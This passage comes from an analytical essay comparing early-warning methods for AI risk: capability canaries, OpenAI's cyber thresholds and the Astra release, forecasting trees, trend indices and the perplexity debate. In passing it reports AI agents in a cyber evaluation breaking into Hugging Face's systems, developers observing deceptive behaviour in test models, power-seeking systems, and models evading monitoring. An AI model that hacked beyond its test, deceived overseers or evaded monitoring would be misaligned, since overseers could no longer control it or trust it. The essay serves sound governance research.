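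So far, the harm has differed from what the milestones measure. The expected rise in attacks had not appeared by September. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many used cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, which made familiar attacks faster and less expensive. AISI's ranges show what the best model can do, and were a poor guide to when ordinary criminals would benefit. The NCSC also warned in November that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Operators whose equipment is decades old would have little time to prepare.

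### A response written in advance

A capability threshold is a milestone, defined as a level of AI ability, at which a developer or regulator has promised to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of several dangerous abilities. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

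OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities it can measure, which would exclude flexible memory as Cremer and Whittlestone defined it.

OpenAI also uses one threshold much like a canary. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI treats this as a sign that AI may be starting to accelerate AI research. By then, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the Critical level will require, so that work has to begin before the warning comes, as Kokotajlo had advised.

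The cyber thresholds gave about six months' notice. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Rather than wait several weeks for proof, OpenAI isolated its test environments, monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

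On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and reported that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It released the model two days later, as announced in *Safety overview* (2026). Only a group of testers initially had access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

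This record is better than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. The company recognised a sign that it had defined more than a year earlier, said so publicly and changed what it was doing. But it also wrote the definition, judged whether the model met it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Only 27 days passed between its first announcement about Astra and the release. Its 2025 rule required a halt until it had specified the safeguards, but in August it paused only part of the work on Astra. Whether that satisfied the rule depends on when OpenAI considered the safeguards specified.

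The threshold also did not cause the summer's most visible interruption, OpenAI's two-week pause in some frontier training. The company paused after agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had thresholds in place, but an actual break-in was still a strong motive for stopping.

### From fluent bots to citizens' juries

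Regulators who want to attach a response to voter manipulation would first have to decide what counts as the milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone assumed in their illustration that clumsy conversation was the main obstacle for social bots. Chatbots now converse fluently. If the assumption was right, manipulation has become easier, but that doesn't mean anyone has changed the result of an election. If bots reach 5% of voters and change the votes of 1% of those they reach, they change 500 votes in every million. Bots that are twice as persuasive change 1,000, which matters only in a very close election, and only if the other side's bots don't cancel the effect. Cremer and Whittlestone noted that the impact of earlier attempts was contested. To learn about the harm, a regulator would have to measure reach and persuasion as well as fluency.

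Cremer and Whittlestone proposed using canaries to focus participatory technology assessment, in which citizens deliberate on a technology and help shape its governance. They did not want only regulators and companies to respond to a warning. A few firms, governments and defence agencies shape AI, and the people it affects know much less about what is coming. Organisers can use citizens' juries, deliberative polls or scenario exercises. Citizens know how a technology affects its users, often learn the technical background quickly, and bring enough different views for some of their errors to cancel out. Public attention and money are limited, so a canary could show which technology to discuss next. Cremer and Whittlestone distinguished this approach from consultations held to legitimise a decision already made.

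Their example of success was Taiwan, where the vTaiwan process has invited citizens to deliberate on technology policy online and in meetings. Its best-known case concerned Uber, which was already operating in Taiwan when the consultation began. This case is good evidence that citizens can deal with a complicated technology, but weaker evidence that they can do so before the technology arrives, which is when a canary is meant to prompt them to deliberate.

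If organisers began recruiting and briefing participants only when a canary fell, a lead time like the one in cybersecurity could run out before the participants had deliberated and the government had responded to their recommendations. It would be better for citizens to deliberate beforehand on which events deserve canaries and what should happen when one falls. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested deliberation on the choice of events, because their method requires an event but has no procedure for choosing one. Deliberation on the response would give the public a say in capability thresholds. At OpenAI, by contrast, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

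### Speeding up progress and crying wolf

A public map of milestones could also help researchers reach them. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that experts who identify the most important obstacles may improve the field's research roadmap, and so shorten the warning time the method is meant to provide. They advised caution, but expected the benefits of informing wider society to outweigh this risk.

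They did not estimate either side, and the size of the risk probably depends on the milestone. AISI found that cyber ability was increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, so developers would have learned little about how to make progress from a map of hacking milestones. A map that identified one neglected idea as the bottleneck for HLMI could be much more useful to them. The organisers could keep such a map confidential, but then citizens could not discuss it.

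The other risk is false alarms. Cremer and Whittlestone accepted more of them when they suggested a low threshold for canaries, and the arithmetic supports them. Let p be the probability that the event is coming. Monitoring pays when

p × loss averted > cost of monitoring

If monitoring costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. But it averts the loss only if someone acts on the warning in time. If that happens in one case out of five, the average loss averted falls to 10, and p has to be above 10%.

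A public alarm has a further cost, because people may take the next one less seriously. Suppose a false alarm costs 4 in lost credibility, and everyone acts on a true one. Raising the alarm then pays when

p × 50 > 1 + (1 − p) × 4

which means that p must be above 5/54, or about 9%. Watching a milestone quietly does not have this cost. A low threshold is therefore right for deciding what to monitor, while a public warning needs stronger evidence.

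It can also be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. In September 2026, three months after the Five Eyes warning, a sceptic could have pointed out that attacks had not risen much. By late November they had, although the attacks that increased were not of a new kind. How much a false alarm damages credibility depends on what people had to do in response. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding a real fire, yet people still leave when one rings, because it takes only a few minutes. A canary that leads a company to check its safeguards can be wrong fairly often, but one that stops a year of research would probably lose its credibility after a single false alarm.

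## How do other ways of choosing indicators compare?

Intelligence analysts were choosing warning signs long before anyone tried to forecast AI. With the indicators technique, they write down several scenarios, list the signs they would expect under each, and keep the signs that tell the scenarios apart. They make the list in advance so that they can't later read whatever happens as confirmation of what they already believed. According to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, such techniques help analysts deal with incomplete and ambiguous information and with the limits of the human mind. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces a passage from Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson's handbook that distinguishes secrets, which someone can discover, from mysteries, such as the future direction of events. A single piece of information rarely resolves a mystery,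 which is a reason to watch several indicators.

The diagnostic value of an indicator is how much more likely it is to appear if the event is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule shows how far the indicator should move an estimate:

odds after the sign = odds before × (probability of the sign if the event is coming / probability of the sign if it is not)

Suppose analysts think an invasion has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Armies move field hospitals to the border 80% of the time when they are about to invade and 20% of the time when they are not. The first rate is 4 times the second, so seeing field hospitals there multiplies the odds by 4, raising them to 1 to 1, or 50%. Armies also hold exercises before 80% of invasions, but they hold them 60% of the time when no invasion is coming. That ratio is only 1.33, so exercises raise the estimate to 25%.

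Counting the outgoing arrows on a map of milestones does not measure this ratio. If every route to HLMI runs through a milestone, the milestone is certain to appear when HLMI is coming, but researchers might also reach it in 90% of the cases in which HLMI is not coming. The ratio would then be 1.11, and reaching the milestone would raise the estimated probability of HLMI from 20% to 22%, however many other milestones it enables. A sign can also have high diagnostic value without enabling anything, as when a canary's collapse warned miners of gas that it did not cause.

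Cremer and Whittlestone drew on Ross Gruetzemacher's 2019 framework of Delphi rounds and milestone maps. Experts in a Delphi study usually answer separately, so they are under less pressure to agree with a senior colleague than in a workshop with a vote. But the framework has the same gap, because a map of how milestones relate does not show how often a milestone would appear without the event, even if a group revises the map carefully.

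### Asking what would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a method that does involve asking people about the event itself. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The event was human extinction caused by AI, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 before 2100.

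In an hour-long interview, each participant estimated the probability of extinction and then proposed earlier developments that would greatly change that estimate. Each development had to be at least 10% likely. Participants usually traced a path through three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, and gave a new probability for each step. FRI's staff turned the proposals into 75 forecasting questions, though some lacked full criteria for a yes or no answer.

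Eight superforecasters judged the questions at about a minute each. The most promising went into a longer survey, with about 20 minutes per question, which the superforecasters and 11 experts answered. For each question they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction given a yes. From these answers the researchers calculated the value of information, which is the amount of uncertainty that a person expects the answer to remove:

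uncertainty at probability p = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value of information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The average weights "yes" and "no" by their probabilities. Dividing this average by the current uncertainty gives the share of uncertainty removed. In the invasion example, learning whether field hospitals have moved would remove about 25% of the uncertainty, and learning whether there are exercises about 3%.

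The table gives the average share for some of the questions that ranked high in at least one group.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the global response barely reduces the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling, or using their money or the internet | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
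| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI spending is high, making AI safe looks hard, and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and convincingly aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Knowing whether a language model would beat a top chess player, for example, would remove almost none of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. This is good evidence that asking experts for informative questions works better than picking popular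 ones, although the websites were not trying to find informative questions.

The ranking within the table is much less reliable. The question about voting and travel came second because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% probability but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers implied that the question would remove 25% of the uncertainty, whereas the same person's answers in the quick survey two months earlier implied 1.8%. Across all the superforecasters' answers on the 2030 questions, the two surveys were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The question about revenue scored zero with every respondent in the quick survey, then came second among the 2030 questions in the longer one.

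The two groups also started with very different estimates of the risk of extinction, averaging 16.8% among the experts and 0.25% among the superforecasters. Which indicators a person finds informative depends on their other beliefs, so a government that adopted the experts' list would watch for quite different things than one that adopted the superforecasters' list.

A more basic problem for early warning is that the formula gives no credit for lead time. The superforecasters' top question requires a million deaths, and nobody can confirm the answer to the experts' top question before 2070 unless a suitable system appears. The experts' answers suggest that signs early enough to be useful are also less informative. Their 2030 questions removed 0.63% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for the later ones.

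FRI expects to begin checking in 2030 whether people change their forecasts as they had predicted. One question, which was not in the longer survey, is due in 2026. The expert who proposed it was thinking of AI that helps to develop AI, but the written version requires any two of three things: three academic reviews written solely by AI in respectable journals, three commercial apps written solely by AI, and a survey showing that most leading authors in mechanical engineering depend on AI. AI could meet two of these conditions without doing any AI research.

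A question about deception, due to resolve in 2030, has similarly drifted from the expert's idea of a deployed system that did something harmful on purpose. It resolves yes if a leading developer publicly reports deceptive behaviour in one of its own advanced models. Developers have reported such behaviour in tests since 2024, so this condition has arguably been met. The superforecasters had expected a yes to roughly triple their estimates of the risk, but a test result would probably not have that effect. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes close to meeting the conditions of the question about power-seeking, which covers autonomous hacking. But that question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system, and a pause in training may not qualify.

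### Following a curve

Trend measures replace the single milestone with a curve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Epoch AI, a research group, analyses the logarithm of this figure, so growth from one hour to two counts as much as growth from eight to sixteen.

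Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model can have a score without taking every test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4.

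These curves can show a change of pace that no list of milestones would reveal. Epoch AI found that growth in the best index score nearly doubled from April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But an analyst needs many later results to distinguish a real change from noise. The data behind the April finding include Gemini 3 Pro, released nineteen months later.

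Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly cannot score much above 93%. One of several conditions in FRI's question about aligned AI is an average of 90% on MMLU, which GPT-4.1 reached 45 years before the question's deadline.

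An index made of many benchmarks can stay useful after one becomes too easy, provided that someone keeps writing harder ones. A ten-point rise in the index shows that a model has improved, but ten points at one end of the scale may matter far more in practice than ten at the other. METR's long tasks tend to need more specialised knowledge than its short ones, so its time horizon measures a mix of persistence and expertise. Neither the index nor the time horizon shows which ability will come next.

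### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trend measure as the basis for limits on AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

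loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point when models began to solve open mathematical problems. These correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, developers would agree on capability thresholds and not cross one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough.

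Perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic agreed that it is an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. In the same figures, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

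OpenAI's own curve supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Growth on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled during that period, so anyone watching only OpenAI's loss would have missed the acceleration.

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model, so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Losses are already hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code and models divide text into tokens differently. The third objection was that if a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training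 environments contributed to recent incidents.

A limit on perplexity would still have some effect. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast). If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a substantial delay, but not the stopping point that OpenAI's chief scientist wants.

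Kaplan proposed also tracking models' ability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear. But his case against perplexity relies on an index that Anthropic calculates internally, so outsiders cannot easily check that index either. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which would help with any of these measures.

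### Four points of comparison

The dispute shows that a measure can be good for forecasting but poor as a limit. The table compares the methods for both uses.

| Method | What experts must judge | Can anyone score the indicator? | Does it explain why the event would follow? | How easy is it to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Which milestones enable which others | Only if someone attaches a test | Yes, through the arrows | Depends on the test |
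| Intelligence indicators | How likely each sign is under each scenario | Usually, if the sign is specific | Partly, through the scenarios | Easy if an adversary knows the list and can fake the signs |
| Conditional trees | The probability of the event given each answer | Yes, if the written criteria are clear | Not necessarily | Varies, since vague criteria invite argument |
| Time horizon and capability index | Which tasks to include | Yes | No | Possible, by training for the tests |
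| Perplexity | Which text to use | Yes, but not yet across companies | No | Very easy, according to Kaplan |

The main strength of canaries is explanation, because they come from a causal map, which suggests where to intervene. FRI did not ask its experts whether one development would cause another, so its trees can identify a warning sign without showing how to prevent what follows.

Canaries are the weakest of the five on scoring. Cremer and Whittlestone called their 2020 map a partial implementation and planned a full study with a broader range of experts. In an article a year later, they still described the method as a prototype that others might put into practice.

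FRI's method would be an inexpensive way to start such a trial. Forecasters could estimate the probability of HLMI by a certain date, then estimate it again assuming that AI has reached a particular milestone. If milestones with many arrows changed the forecasts no more than milestones with few, counting arrows would be a poor way to choose canaries. The organisers would need more than eight forecasters, and should ask each one twice, because FRI's respondents changed their answers so much within two months.

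Gaming is harder to compare because it depends on what happens when an indicator appears. OpenAI tracked perplexity privately for years and had little reason to make its own results look worse. A binding limit would give every developer a reason to do so. Similarly, if reaching a canary such as flexible memory obliged a company to stop, the company would gain by arguing that its system's memory was not really flexible.
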